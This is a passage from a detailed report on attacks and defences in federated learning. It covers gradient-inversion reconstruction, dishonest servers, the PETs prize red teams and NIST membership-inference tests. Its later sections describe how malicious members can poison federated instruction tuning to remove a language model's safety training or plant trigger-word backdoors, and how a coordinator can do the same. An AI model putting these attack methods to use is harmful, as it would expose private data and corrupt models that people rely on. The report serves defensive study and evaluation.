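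Du and colleagues found that search attacks worked well only on pictures smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches under 30, and only early in training. Reconstructions also lost private details. A reconstructed clock, for instance, was recognisable but did not show the right time. Exact recovery is not limited to early training, however. In experiments by Boenisch and colleagues, a curious server could extract 23% of CIFAR-10 pictures before training and 27% after 30 passes over the data.

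Batch normalisation layers, which many image models contain, also affect how easily a server can reconstruct clients' data. These layers keep running averages of the data passing through them. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* that the published attacks were impractical when clients updated these averages, then built one that worked under that condition.

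### Recovering text from language models

Text used to be harder to recover than images, because a small error can turn one word into another. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), a leading earlier attack relied on clients switching off dropout, a common source of randomness in training, and on the attacker knowing the exact length of each text.

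Newer attacks use the structure of the gradient. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, a list of d numbers. The gradient for certain layers is a combination of the vectors for the tokens in the batch. If the batch has fewer than d tokens, their vectors span only part of the d-dimensional space, and the server can test which tokens have vectors in that part.

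In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) turned this test into a gradual search, which tolerates noise better than a yes-or-no check. They attacked Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using texts of 16 tokens and one training step. The table shows how closely the recovered tokens matched the originals, ignoring order, with 100 meaning a perfect match. Each column corresponds to a standard deviation of the noise they added to every number in the gradient.

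| Texts in the batch | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

An older attack that used the yes-or-no check scored zero at every noise level. The noise did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy after fine-tuning, which fell only when the standard deviation exceeded 0.01. Scores around 20 may reflect little more than common words. Kalikman and colleagues describe the noisy settings as defended by differential privacy, but they chose the noise for its effect on accuracy, not to meet a stated ε.

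An ordinary client can also reconstruct other clients' data, as Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) show in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*. The attacker uses the change in the global model to work out the average of the other clients' gradients. It then proposes likely sentences, checks each against that average, subtracts the contribution of the confirmed ones and repeats. In a test with a small model and 4 clients with 32 film-review sentences each, the first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and further passes raised the total to 100. The batch held more than twice as many tokens as the model's d, a range in which earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly.

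Secure aggregation would not stop this attack, because it uses only the combined result. Clipping had no effect either. Adding noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested, but TIGER shows that an attack's failure under noise may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence.

The attack's recovery rate fell to about 42% with 512 sentences in the round. The abstract gives a precision of 100%, meaning that every sentence the attack confirmed was genuine, but in the tests on longer emails precision fell to 80% at 64 tokens and 67% at 96. The attack works fully only on one family of models, in which two parts of each layer run in parallel. Shrikanth and colleagues report that the number of local steps made no difference. This is surprising given the results for images, and their equations assume that each client sends a single gradient.

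### Servers that alter the model

A dishonest server can set the model's weights so that a neuron is more likely to respond to only one example. Boenisch and colleagues designed "trap weights" to do this. They make half of each neuron's weights negative and the other half positive but slightly smaller in magnitude, so most inputs give a negative z and contribute nothing to that neuron's gradient. In batches of 100 ImageNet images, trap weights raised exact recovery from 22% to 46%. For film reviews, it rose from 25% to 65%.

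In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl and colleagues (2021) added a layer to the model. Its neurons all measure the same property of a picture, such as brightness, but each has a different threshold. If one neuron responds to pictures brighter than 0.50 and the next to pictures brighter than 0.51, subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves only the pictures in the range, or bin, between those values. In one demonstration, 300 bins were enough to recover most of a batch of 64 pictures. Pictures that share a bin come out blended, but if every bin were equally likely, about 81% of the pictures would be alone in theirs. The attack also worked on a client that took eight training steps with eight pictures each.

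Local training weakens these attacks but does not reliably stop them. *No More Guessing* (2026) tested an attack on a client that held 1,024 census income records and trained for several steps before replying. The attack recovered at least 25% of the records perfectly, and more than half in most settings, though the learning rate was very low.

Researchers disagree about whether dishonest servers are a realistic threat. Du and colleagues consider the assumption excessive because clients could notice an odd extra layer or large changes to the weights. *Hear No Evil* (2025) presents a detector for clients and argues that, with such detection in place, these attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems. Boenisch and colleagues, however, point out that federated learning is supposed to protect people from an untrustworthy operator. *ARES* (2026) describes an attack that changes only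 the weights, and adds that someone who broke into the server briefly could carry it out.

Detection would help, but the operator often supplies the client software that would do it. A dishonest operator could leave the detector out unless outsiders can check that software. An attacker who knows the detector could also design changes to evade it, as attackers do with robust aggregation rules. The operator can also target one person in one round, which leaves very little for others to notice.

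### Different models for different clients

Secure aggregation hides each client's update inside a sum, but the server still chooses the model each client uses to compute its update. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server can exploit this by sending different models to different clients.

The server sends the genuine model to the target and sends every other client a model with a layer whose ReLU neurons never activate, so those clients' gradients are zero. In the earlier three-client example, A, B and C contributed 40, −60 and 60 to the sum. If the server sends the disabled model to B and C, they contribute zero, and the sum of 40 is A's update. The random masks still cancel correctly, so the attack doesn't depend on a flaw in the cryptography, and it works with any number of clients.

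Clients other than the target could easily notice that their gradients were zero, so Pasquini and colleagues built a less noticeable version that disables only two parameters for those clients. For the target, the server trains the model so that these two parameters receive a gradient only if a particular picture is in the batch. The server can then tell from the sum whether the target has that picture. In tests with batches of up to 128, it was right about 99% of the time in most settings and more than 96% in the worst. The errors were false positives, often caused by similar pictures.

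Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend verifying that all clients received the same model. For example, clients could compare hashes of the model, which are short fingerprints that change if any parameter changes, as long as the server can't tamper with the comparison. This check wouldn't detect trap weights that the server sends to everyone.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing the total for a parameter only if enough honest clients sent a non-zero value for it. This would block the two-parameter attack, in which only the target sends a non-zero value. However, the protocol shows the server which parameters each client changed. In language models that store their input vectors separately from their output vectors, a client's update changes only the input vectors for tokens in its text, so the server could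 learn which tokens the client used.

### Noise that doesn't depend on the server

Differential privacy adds noise to limit what anyone can learn from the result. If the server adds the noise, clients must trust the server. If each client adds enough to protect itself, the total becomes very noisy. With 1,000 clients that each add noise of standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 32σ.

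In distributed differential privacy, each client adds only a share of the noise, with standard deviation σ/√1000 in this example. The combined noise has standard deviation σ, and secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the total. A server can weaken this protection with fake clients. If it controls 900 of the 1,000 clients and they add no noise, the standard deviation falls to 0.32σ. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) lists this weakness and poor scaling among the reasons for Google's move to a different design.

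Another option is to split the server's job between organisations. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers generate the noise jointly. Each computes the new global model and compares its hash with the others', so they can detect a server that tampers with the result. Clients no longer have to trust a single operator, but they must trust that the three won't collude.

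### Attested hardware and public server code

In Google's new design, the client's device approves in advance what may happen to its data inside the trusted execution environment. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes the approval as a graph of permitted transformations. The design can also train language models too large for a phone, because the trusted execution environment computes the gradients.

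The protection depends on attestation, in which the hardware proves to a remote party which program it is running. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) sets out what a client checks in a similar system before it sends anything:

1. The hash of the running program matches the one published with the source code.
2. The settings that the operator used to start the program are acceptable.
3. The encryption key came from inside the protected hardware, so nobody outside it can read the message.

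In Google's system, a separate key management service, also running in protected hardware, checks the program before the data can be decrypted. Outsiders who verify the service's code also confirm the limit on total privacy loss. This protects clients only if somebody reads the published code, because attestation can't show that the code is free of mistakes.

Even correct code can leak data through a side channel, such as how long a computation takes or how much memory it uses. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) identifies several side channels in Google's platform that an insider could use to bypass its differential privacy guarantee. A test of this design therefore has to cover attacks by someone with an employee's access to the machines.

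### Hiding updates while checking them for poison

Secure aggregation protects clients from the server but makes it harder to protect the model from malicious clients, because it hides the individual updates that most robust aggregation rules need to compare. Those rules can also increase leakage. Krum, for example, uses a single client's update as the result of the round, so any participant can recover that update by subtracting the old model from the new one. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a client that sends manipulated updates to reconstruct other clients' data, and reports that standard defences for robustness or privacy can make this attack worse.

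*RoFL* (2021) offers a compromise. Each client proves that its hidden update is within a size limit, so the server can enforce norm clipping without seeing the update. The client first sends a commitment to each parameter change w, a number that fixes w without revealing it:

C = gʷhʳ

Here g and h are public, and r is a random number that only the client knows. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two values:

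gʷ¹hʳ¹ · gʷ²hʳ² = gʷ¹⁺ʷ²hʳ¹⁺ʳ²

The server can therefore check that the total it receives matches what the clients committed to. Each client also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that every committed value lies in the allowed range but reveals nothing else about it.

These proofs take a lot of computation. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), the proof's length grows only logarithmically with the number of values, but the time to create and verify it grows linearly. With 1,000 clients and a million parameters, the server has to verify a billion values per round.

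RoFL can limit either the change to any one parameter or the norm of the whole update. The norm limit requires considerably more work from clients, who must also commit to the square of every change and prove bounds on it. But a limit on individual changes is a poor substitute. In a model with a million parameters, an update could change every parameter by no more than 0.003 and still have a norm of 3. An honest client's update with the same norm would fail the check if it changed only a few parameters.

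At best, the proofs give the server what norm clipping would have given it, so they don't stop backdoors that work within the cap.

Attested hardware could ease the conflict further, because a program running inside it can inspect individual updates without revealing them to the operator. If the hardware also computes the updates, as in the new Gboard design, it can clip them itself, so the client doesn't have to supply a proof.

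### Measuring leakage with canary clients

A tester can check a privacy guarantee by planting canaries, artificial clients whose influence on the model is easy to detect. In the method of *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023), each canary sends an update in its own fixed, random direction, at the maximum permitted length, every time the server selects it. After training, the tester measures how closely the final model aligns with each canary's direction, using the cosine of the angle between them.

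If a canary had no influence, the cosine would be close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d for a model with d parameters. With a million parameters, that is 0.001, and only about 1% of unused random directions would score above 0.0023. Suppose half of the canaries do. Someone who guesses "took part" for every score above 0.0023 would then be right about 50% of the participants and wrong about 1% of the others. The definition of differential privacy requires

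0.50 ≤ e^ε × 0.01 + δ,

so with a tiny δ, ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If the operator had promised an ε of 3, the promise would be false or the software faulty, provided there were enough canaries to rule out chance.

The published method fits a normal distribution to all the canaries' scores instead of using one threshold. In simulations of a single noisy release with a million dimensions, its estimates averaged 10.0, 2.96 and 0.99, compared with calculated values of 10, 3 and 1. The method needs only one training run because the canaries take part alongside the real clients.

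A low estimate doesn't prove that the promise holds. The method uses only the final model, whereas the usual calculation of ε covers someone who sees the global model after every round. It also doesn't measure what a server could learn by reading individual updates. Testing for that requires running the inversion attacks from the server's position, with the real system's batch size, number of local steps and stage of training, and on planted texts or pictures so that nobody's private data is exposed. The tester should also send altered models, and different models to different clients, and record whether any client refuses to train.

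## The UK–US prize challenges and their red teams

Between July 2022 and March 2023, the UK and US governments ran parallel competitions in which "blue teams" built privacy-preserving federated systems and "red teams" attacked them. The organisers called these the PETs Prize Challenges, after privacy-enhancing technologies, which include secure aggregation and differential privacy. NIST and the National Science Foundation sponsored the American contest. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, and Innovate UK, a funding agency, sponsored the British one. Nobody could enter both contests. NIST says the combined prize pool was $1.6 million.

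### Two tasks on synthetic data

In the financial-crime task, teams trained a model to spot anomalous payments. Innovate UK's *Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief* (2022) describes two synthetic datasets with about 4 million rows in total. Swift, the company that carries payment messages between banks, held roughly a month of transactions among 50 institutions, with each transaction labelled as anomalous or not. The banks held account details and warning flags such as "account frozen" or "name mismatch".

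In most federations, every client has the same kind of records about different people. Here, information about a single payment was split between Swift and the banks, so no party could compute a complete update alone. *A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection* (2023), by the team that came third in the American contest, notes that existing federated frameworks couldn't be applied directly because of this split.

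The pandemic task used a simulated population of Virginia, with over 7 million people and nine weeks of daily contacts. Teams had to predict each person's risk of infection without pooling the health and movement data.

The organisers used synthetic data to avoid exposing anyone's records, but this limits what the results can show, because a real bank's data could be easier or harder to model and to reconstruct. Swift generated the first payment data from normal and uniform distributions, with none of the statistical properties of its real traffic. The organisers promised better bank data for the second stage.

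### Stages, prizes and scoring

The US challenge had four stages. NIST's *Competition Rules* (2022) gives the dates, and Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* gives the prize totals.

| Stage | Dates | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Concept papers | July to September 2022 | $55,000 |
| Working systems | October 2022 to January 2023 | $360,000 |
| Red teaming | November 2022 to February 2023 | $120,000 |
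| Open-source release | By 20 April 2023 | $140,000 |

The British contest had the first three stages, with £40,000 for red teams.

Judges scored each working system out of 100: 35 points for privacy, 20 for accuracy, 20 for efficiency and scalability, 10 for usability and explainability, 10 for innovation and 5 for adaptability. They compared it with a model that the same team had trained on pooled data without privacy protection. To stop teams from achieving privacy with a useless model, the rules set minimum levels of both privacy and accuracy, and judges were to compare leakage at a fixed level of accuracy. With differential privacy, for example, they could look for the smallest ε at which the private model's accuracy came within a set margin of the unprotected model's.

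The organisers barred trusted execution environments and other special hardware, because every system had to run on the same machines. The results are therefore of little use for judging designs that rely on such hardware, such as Gboard's new one.

More than 50 concept papers led to 11 complete American submissions, seven for financial crime and four for the pandemic. The judges sent four of the financial crime submissions and three of the pandemic submissions to the red teams.

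### What the red teams received

The red teams had to be independent of the blue teams they attacked. ETH SRI, a research group at ETH Zurich that had published attacks on federated learning, won the American red-team contest. Anthony Cardillo, a doctor in New York who worked alone, came second, and Blackbird Labs, a three-person team from Ohio with experience in financial fraud, came third. Trūata, a privacy company that entered six data scientists, won the British contest.

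Red teams spent about two months preparing with the concept papers and sample data. The American attack period then ran from 13 to 28 February 2023. Each team was assigned up to five systems and had to attack all of them, so a team with five had about three days for each.

The red teams had much better access than most real attackers would. The UK rules in DrivenData's *Problem Description* promised them the source code, the trained models, the evaluation data and every message between clients and the server during simulated training. A red team could therefore act as a curious server without breaking into anything.

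For each system, a team submitted its attack code and a report of up to four pages, which had to cover the assumptions behind the attack, its realism and possible fixes. Judges gave up to 40 points for how completely the attack broke or tested the system's privacy claims, 30 for realism, 20 for whether it would work on other systems and 10 for innovation. Under the American rules, teams were also asked to explain unsuccessful attacks, since these could be evidence that a system was robust.

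### What they found

ETH SRI told Qi that its attacks on the financial systems were highly generalisable and recovered the banks' flags, treated as yes-or-no values, with near-perfect accuracy. On the pandemic task, the team found that the systems had little practical value and did no better than models trained locally with more privacy.

Dekoninck and Dimitrov (2023), in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs*, write that the ETH team managed to "significantly compromise all the systems we evaluated". This claim covers data theft but also other failures. Some of the team's reports accepted that a system was relatively secure, but showed that its predictions were close to random or that a simpler design would balance privacy and accuracy better. Many of the flaws arose because blue teams misunderstood the requirements or how the parties would interact.

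The financial task made such mistakes easy, as a design from Visa Research shows. The design reduces each flag to "normal" or "abnormal", and Swift computes the model update for both possibilities. Swift, the bank and a third party then run a multi-party computation, a cryptographic protocol that combines their inputs without revealing them. The bank supplies the real flag, the third party adds noise, and the protocol selects the correct update.

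Suppose the two candidate updates for a parameter are +0.2 and −0.5. If the protocol returned one of them without noise, Swift could read the flag from the result, however good the cryptography was. The noise prevents this during training.

When the finished model scores a payment, Swift again computes two possible results, say 0.10 and 0.85, and a protocol with the bank selects one. If Swift sees the exact score, it can tell which result was selected and so learns the flag. Visa's summary mentions no noise at this step, though the full design may have had another safeguard. It isn't public whether ETH SRI attacked this system or used this method.

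Very little else is public. Red teams signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the American rules said the organisers would not release the judges' evaluation results to participants or the public. UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners* names Trūata as the best British red team without describing its attacks. According to the page, judges chose the winning systems partly on the basis of the attacks, but outsiders can't check how much the attacks mattered. In the American pandemic contest, each of the three finalists won a prize, so the red teams can only have affected their order.

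The rules also reserved the open-source prizes for systems "validated as privacy-preserving through Red Team testing". This requirement is hard to reconcile with ETH SRI's account, unless the judges considered the flaws minor or ETH SRI did not attack the best systems.

### A membership attack from NIST's 2025 exercise

In a later exercise, NIST (2025) invited the public to attack federated models trained on genetic data, and published the problems and leaderboards. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes one entry, so outsiders can examine the attack. The entry used membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data, and did best at this in two of the three privacy settings.

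Four clients each trained a model to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker controlled the server, and Client 4 helped by revealing its training records. The attacker had to work out which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 other plants. The attacker could send records to the clients' models and see the predictions, but could not look inside the models.

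The attack relies on overfitting, a model's tendency to be more confident about examples it has already seen. If a model gives the correct colour a probability of 0.98, its loss is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. At a probability of 0.55, the loss is about 0.60. A low loss suggests that the record was in the training data, but some unseen plants are also easy to classify. Bertoli therefore combined several signals:

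1. For each client, the attacker has "relevant" records, only some of which the client trained on, and "external" records that no client used. Seven standard classifiers learn to tell these groups apart from the model's predictions. Their training labels are poor, since 10 of Client 4's 23 relevant records weren't in its training data.
2. A final classifier takes the seven scores and the loss, and learns from Client 4's correct labels how to combine them.
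3. The attacker adjusts the final classifier to each of the other three clients, using external records.
4. A plant goes to the client with the highest score if that score is high for that client and at least 1.5 times the average across the three. With scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the average is 0.15, so 0.30 passes the second test. (In the contest itself, Bertoli resolved conflicting scores by eye and wrote this rule afterwards.)

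Clients could defend themselves by adding noise during training. The table compares the attack's success with the accuracy of models that Bertoli trained in a separate simulation of 50 federated rounds.

| | No noise | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertoli's attack | 53.4% | 38.4% | 24.7% |
| Best comparison attack | 30.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Model accuracy | About 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

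At ε = 200, the attack placed 28 of the 73 plants correctly, compared with about 19 (26%) by guessing, so some information probably still leaked. At ε = 10, it did no better than guessing, but the model had become almost useless. The attacked models were trained for 100 passes over their data, which encourages overfitting, so a normal federation might leak less.

Bertoli ran a second test on Client 4 alone, in which the attack at ε = 200 found 4 of its 13 training records with at most one false alarm among 103 others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 13 were among the 23 relevant records labelled as training data in the examples used to train the seven classifiers. Someone who recognised those 23 records and ranked them at random would do at least as well about a quarter of the time.

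### NIST's less reassuring results

The organisers were less optimistic about noise as a defence. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) reports that the most successful membership attack reached 80% against the most vulnerable client, and that the best attacks worked about equally well without noise and with noise at ε = 200 or ε = 10. The designers had also found that noise ruined a model's predictions at levels far too low to stop membership inference.

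Bertoli's percentages describe one attacker's success across all the clients, while NIST's 80% is the best result on the weakest client. Luck could explain part of that best result, because each client has so few records. But a defender has to protect the weakest client too, and the formal guarantee is weak at these settings. At ε = 10, it allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, when one record is added or removed.

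Reconstruction was harder. NIST selected about 30 genes that were enough to identify more than 80% of individuals, and attackers recovered less than 10% of those genes on the soybean data. NIST gave a second reconstruction problem, using dog DNA, to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and separately to MITRE, a research organisation. Both made better use of the data's encoding, and accuracy reached up to 40%. Attempts to tell whether an update included a hound remained close to chance. One contestant had built a highly successful attack with the standard version of GPT-4o, so attackers may no longer need much expertise.

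### Poisoning was not tested

Two strengths of the prize challenges were that teams had to write down their threat models before they built anything and that the attackers tested working code. Cardillo, for example, looked for mistakes in how teams had implemented sound cryptography, which a concept paper would not reveal. However, the threat profile covered only part of what a hostile participant can do. Innovate UK told teams to consider malicious clients and servers, including a bank that an outside attacker had taken over. But it named only two attacks, membership inference and attribute inference (deducing a hidden fact about someone in the data), and mentioned other security vulnerabilities in general terms.

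The red teams had instructions to run privacy attacks, and the largest share of their marks depended on a system's privacy claims. A team that showed how a bank could corrupt the fraud model would have been unlikely to score well.

A criminal could benefit from having a bank insider remove the warning flags from certain accounts, because the model might then treat payments through those accounts as normal. The organisers tested federations with up to ten bank nodes, so one compromised node could be a tenth of the bank nodes, a far larger share than an attacker would be expected to control in a federation of a billion phones.

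One finalist did claim protection against model poisoning. ZS Associates, which came third in the American pandemic contest, told Qi that encrypting model updates would counter it. Encryption can stop an outsider from altering an update on its way to the server, but a malicious client can still encrypt and send a poisoned update.

The organisers could have tested this with little extra infrastructure. Their software already trained every system from scratch with simulated clients, so they could have let a red team replace one client's data or code and then compared the finished models. They could also have changed the schedule, which left no time for blue teams to fix flaws and red teams to attack again.

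NIST and the UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (formerly the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation) later published a series of articles in which prizewinners discussed threat models, scalability and deployment. NIST's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* reports that researchers were adapting poisoning defences such as FLTrust to systems that hide updates, but that much of this work had not yet reached practical software libraries. In the 2025 exercise, NIST listed poisoning among the vulnerabilities of federated learning but set problems only on membership inference and reconstruction.

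## A few known organisations: federated fine-tuning of language models and shared software

Banks and hospitals that train a model together usually know who the other members are. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that crafted updates are unlikely to be a major risk in such cross-silo federations, because members have signed contracts and professionals maintain their software. They also found that data poisoning was completely ineffective in these federations, even under plain averaging. Both conclusions are about untargeted attacks.

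A contract gives an organisation a good reason not to cheat. It does less to deter an employee with a grudge, and nothing to deter a hacker who has broken into the organisation's network. It also doesn't help when an honest member trains on poisoned data it found online.

### The FeTS brain-tumour network

Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer, on MRI scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Only 55 of the sites were independent members. The other 16 had already published their data, which the organisers added as a separate node. Six of the 55 members stayed out of training so that their patients' data could be used to test the model.

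To join, a site needed suitable scans and the approval of its ethics board. Security staff at the sites interviewed the organisers and could read the software's source code. The software used an open-source library described in *OpenFL*. The sites confirmed each other's identities through personal contact. They sent their updates over encrypted connections to a server at the University of Pennsylvania, which averaged them inside a trusted execution environment.

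These measures keep outsiders out and hide the updates from the server's operator, but they don't check whether an admitted site is sending an honest update. The server took a plain average of the updates, weighted by how much data each site had. Pati and colleagues list poisoned updates among the remaining threats and describe the network as one of trusted sites.

Bad data got in by accident. For example, some of Site 48's 46 cases had wrong tumour outlines. The organisers checked the model's scores by hand during training and caught the errors that clearly lowered the global score, but they found Site 48's errors only after training ended, from the model's unusually low score on that site's own data. Those errors didn't noticeably harm the global model, probably because Site 48 held less than 1% of the data.

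An insider at another site could do more damage. The four largest members held about a third of all the data, so each had about 8% of the weight on average. That is 800 times the ceiling the production study proposed for crafted updates from phones. Each site measures the model on its own validation data, so an insider could also avoid the low score that exposed Site 48 by keeping the validation labels correct and poisoning the rest.

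### Removing a language model's safety training

In federated instruction tuning, several organisations fine-tune a language model on examples of requests and good answers. They rarely retrain the whole model. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze each large weight matrix W₀ and train only a small addition to it, called an adapter:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here r is a small number called the rank, and α sets the strength of the addition. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With r = 32, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The members send only B and A to the server.

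In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) simulated ten members, three of them malicious. The honest members trained on real conversations between people and chatbots. The malicious ones trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They could generate these pairs with another language model or take them from public safety datasets, which label unsafe answers so that developers can train models to avoid them. Each member had 500 examples, and the server selected three members in each of 100 rounds. The starting model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, before any safety training, so any safe behaviour had to come from the members' data.

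The table shows the results when a language model wrote the malicious data. The safety scores are the share of harmful requests that the finished model handled safely, according to a simple text-matching check and to a language model acting as judge. Helpfulness is a score out of ten on ordinary requests.

| | Safety, text matching | Safety, judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.9% | 66.2% | 4.19 |
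| Attack, plain average | 43.3% | 11.4% | 4.19 |
| Attack, Krum | 50.4% | 16.7% | 4.14 |
| Attack, then repair with existing data | 71.2% | 34.3% | 4.19 |
| Attack, then repair with another model's data | 78.1% | 83.1% | 4.18 |
| Attack, then repair with the model's own data | 76.0% | 72.7% | 3.89 |

An operator who measured only helpfulness would have seen no change at all. Krum did best of the six older defences in this setting, and it recovered very little. (The abstract gives a 70% reduction in safety and says that existing defences regain at most 4%. Neither figure fits the tables, in which the judge's score falls by as much as 55 percentage points and one defence, DnC, regains 15 points on the text-matching check in one setting.)

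In a test with public harmful data and a different set of honest conversations, a single malicious member among ten cut the text-matching score from 79.0% to 54.8%. Under Krum, the score fell further, to 47.7%.

### Why the older defences missed it

Robust aggregation rules are meant to detect updates that differ from the rest. Ye and colleagues point out that malicious and honest members both teach the model to answer requests directly and in detail. The researchers compared updates from ten members, four of them malicious, and the malicious updates didn't form a separate cluster. Krum, one of these rules, gave no weight to two of the honest members.

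The set-up also made defence difficult. With only three updates in a round, Krum's guarantee doesn't cover even one attacker. With three attackers among ten members, about 18% of rounds would include at least two of them, and rules that rely on an honest majority can't be expected to work in those rounds. A federation like FeTS, where every member takes part in every round, would avoid this particular problem.

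### Repairing the model after training

After the last round, the server repairs the combined adapter by fine-tuning it for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which mix refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to ordinary ones. The repair doesn't involve finding the attackers. Ye and colleagues tried taking the examples from existing datasets, from another language model, and from the damaged model itself, which they prompted with a reminder about safety.

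The repair worked best with examples from another model, which made the attacked model safer than the unattacked one. This is partly because the repair is safety training, which the original federation had lacked. On the second set of honest conversations, the repair raised the unattacked model's score from the judge from 43.3% to 74.6%. The repair was much weaker with existing data, and in the worst setting it raised the judge's score only from 5.8% to 13.3%.

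The repair suits this attack because the damage shows up on openly harmful requests, which the server can write itself. A backdoor with a secret trigger may well survive the repair, because the server can't include the trigger in its examples.

### Why accuracy can hold up while safety collapses

Ye and colleagues used data poisoning against plain averaging in a small federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning harmless in a similar setting, but the two results are compatible because Shejwalkar's group measured accuracy, while Ye's measured how the model handled harmful requests.

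Suppose ten members with equal weight all take part in every round. For a parameter that matters for ordinary answers, the nine honest members send +1 and the attacker sends −1. The average is +0.8, so the model still improves. For a parameter that matters only for harmful requests, the honest members send 0 if they have no examples of such requests. The attacker's −1 then moves the parameter by −0.1 each round, or −10 over 100 rounds. A real model doesn't divide its parameters so neatly, and honest members' data will contain some refusals. But an attacker clearly has more effect where honest members have few examples to counteract the attack, as with the backdoors on rare inputs.

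Professional software maintenance is no obstacle to this attack either. The malicious member runs the official program without modification and changes only the data.

### Detecting poisoned adapters from their parameters

The safety attack also works on newer models. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Safe-FedLLM* on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). On Llama, two malicious members out of ten cut the judge's safety score from 75.8% to 20.8%. With three malicious members, the score fell to 14.8%, and none of seven older defences raised it above 20.6%.

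Tao and colleagues found that malicious adapters can be recognised after all, if the server has labelled examples to learn from. Before the federation starts, they train a simple classifier on the changes that harmless and harmful data make to the B matrices in the model's first layer. For a normalised change x, the classifier gives a probability that the update is malicious,

s = σ(aᵀx + c),

where a and c are learned and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The server then gives suspicious members less weight. This doesn't really conflict with what Ye and colleagues saw. Two groups of updates can look alike in overall direction and still differ consistently in a few numbers, and a classifier with labelled examples can find those.

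The classifier became less precise as training went on, because the global model kept changing. To avoid this, the version with the best overall results has each member also train a "shadow" adapter, separate from the global model and used only for detection. With three malicious members, this version restored the judge's score to 77.1%. But because members train their own shadow adapters, a malicious member could presumably train its shadow on clean data and poison only the real adapter.

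The classifier was also trained on the same harmful datasets that the attackers later used, though on different examples, and the attackers in the main experiments did not try to evade it. The classifier requires every member to start from the same random adapter, and one trained for one model may not work on another.

Attackers can also exploit the two-part structure of an adapter. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes an attack on systems where members submit A and B separately and the server never checks the combined update, BA. Suppose honest members send values of about 1 in each part, giving a product of about 1, and the server accepts values up to 3 in each part. An attacker can send 3 and 3, giving a product of 9. To limit what an adapter does to the model, the server therefore has to check BA as well as A and B.

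### Honest members and a dishonest coordinator

A backdoor can enter a model even if every member keeps to its contract. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) assumed that the server and all ten members were honest, but that some members had picked up poisoned examples from public or crowd-sourced data. The trigger could be a common word such as "Firstly". When 10% of the training data was poisoned and every member held some of it, the backdoor worked on 93% to 99.5% of inputs containing the trigger. When 2% was poisoned, it still worked on more than 70%. Accuracy on other questions hardly changed.

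The abstract's claim that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective" here is too strong. Krum and FreqFed, a filter that analyses the updates' frequency patterns, kept the attack success rate near zero while fewer than half of the members had poisoned data. They failed once affected members were the majority. That could easily happen if most members downloaded the same popular dataset.

Members can also download adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters and that users often merge them into a model after only a quick check. The paper also shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in adapters, despite their small size. A federation that starts from a downloaded adapter could pass such a backdoor to every member.

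The coordinator is also an insider threat. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes an attack in which the coordinating server plants a backdoor in a question-answering model without having the members' data. In tests across four subject areas, the poisoned models' answers were almost indistinguishable in quality from those of clean models. Relying on the server to screen updates gives members no protection against this attack, so they need to test the model they get back.

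### Testing an adapter by its behaviour

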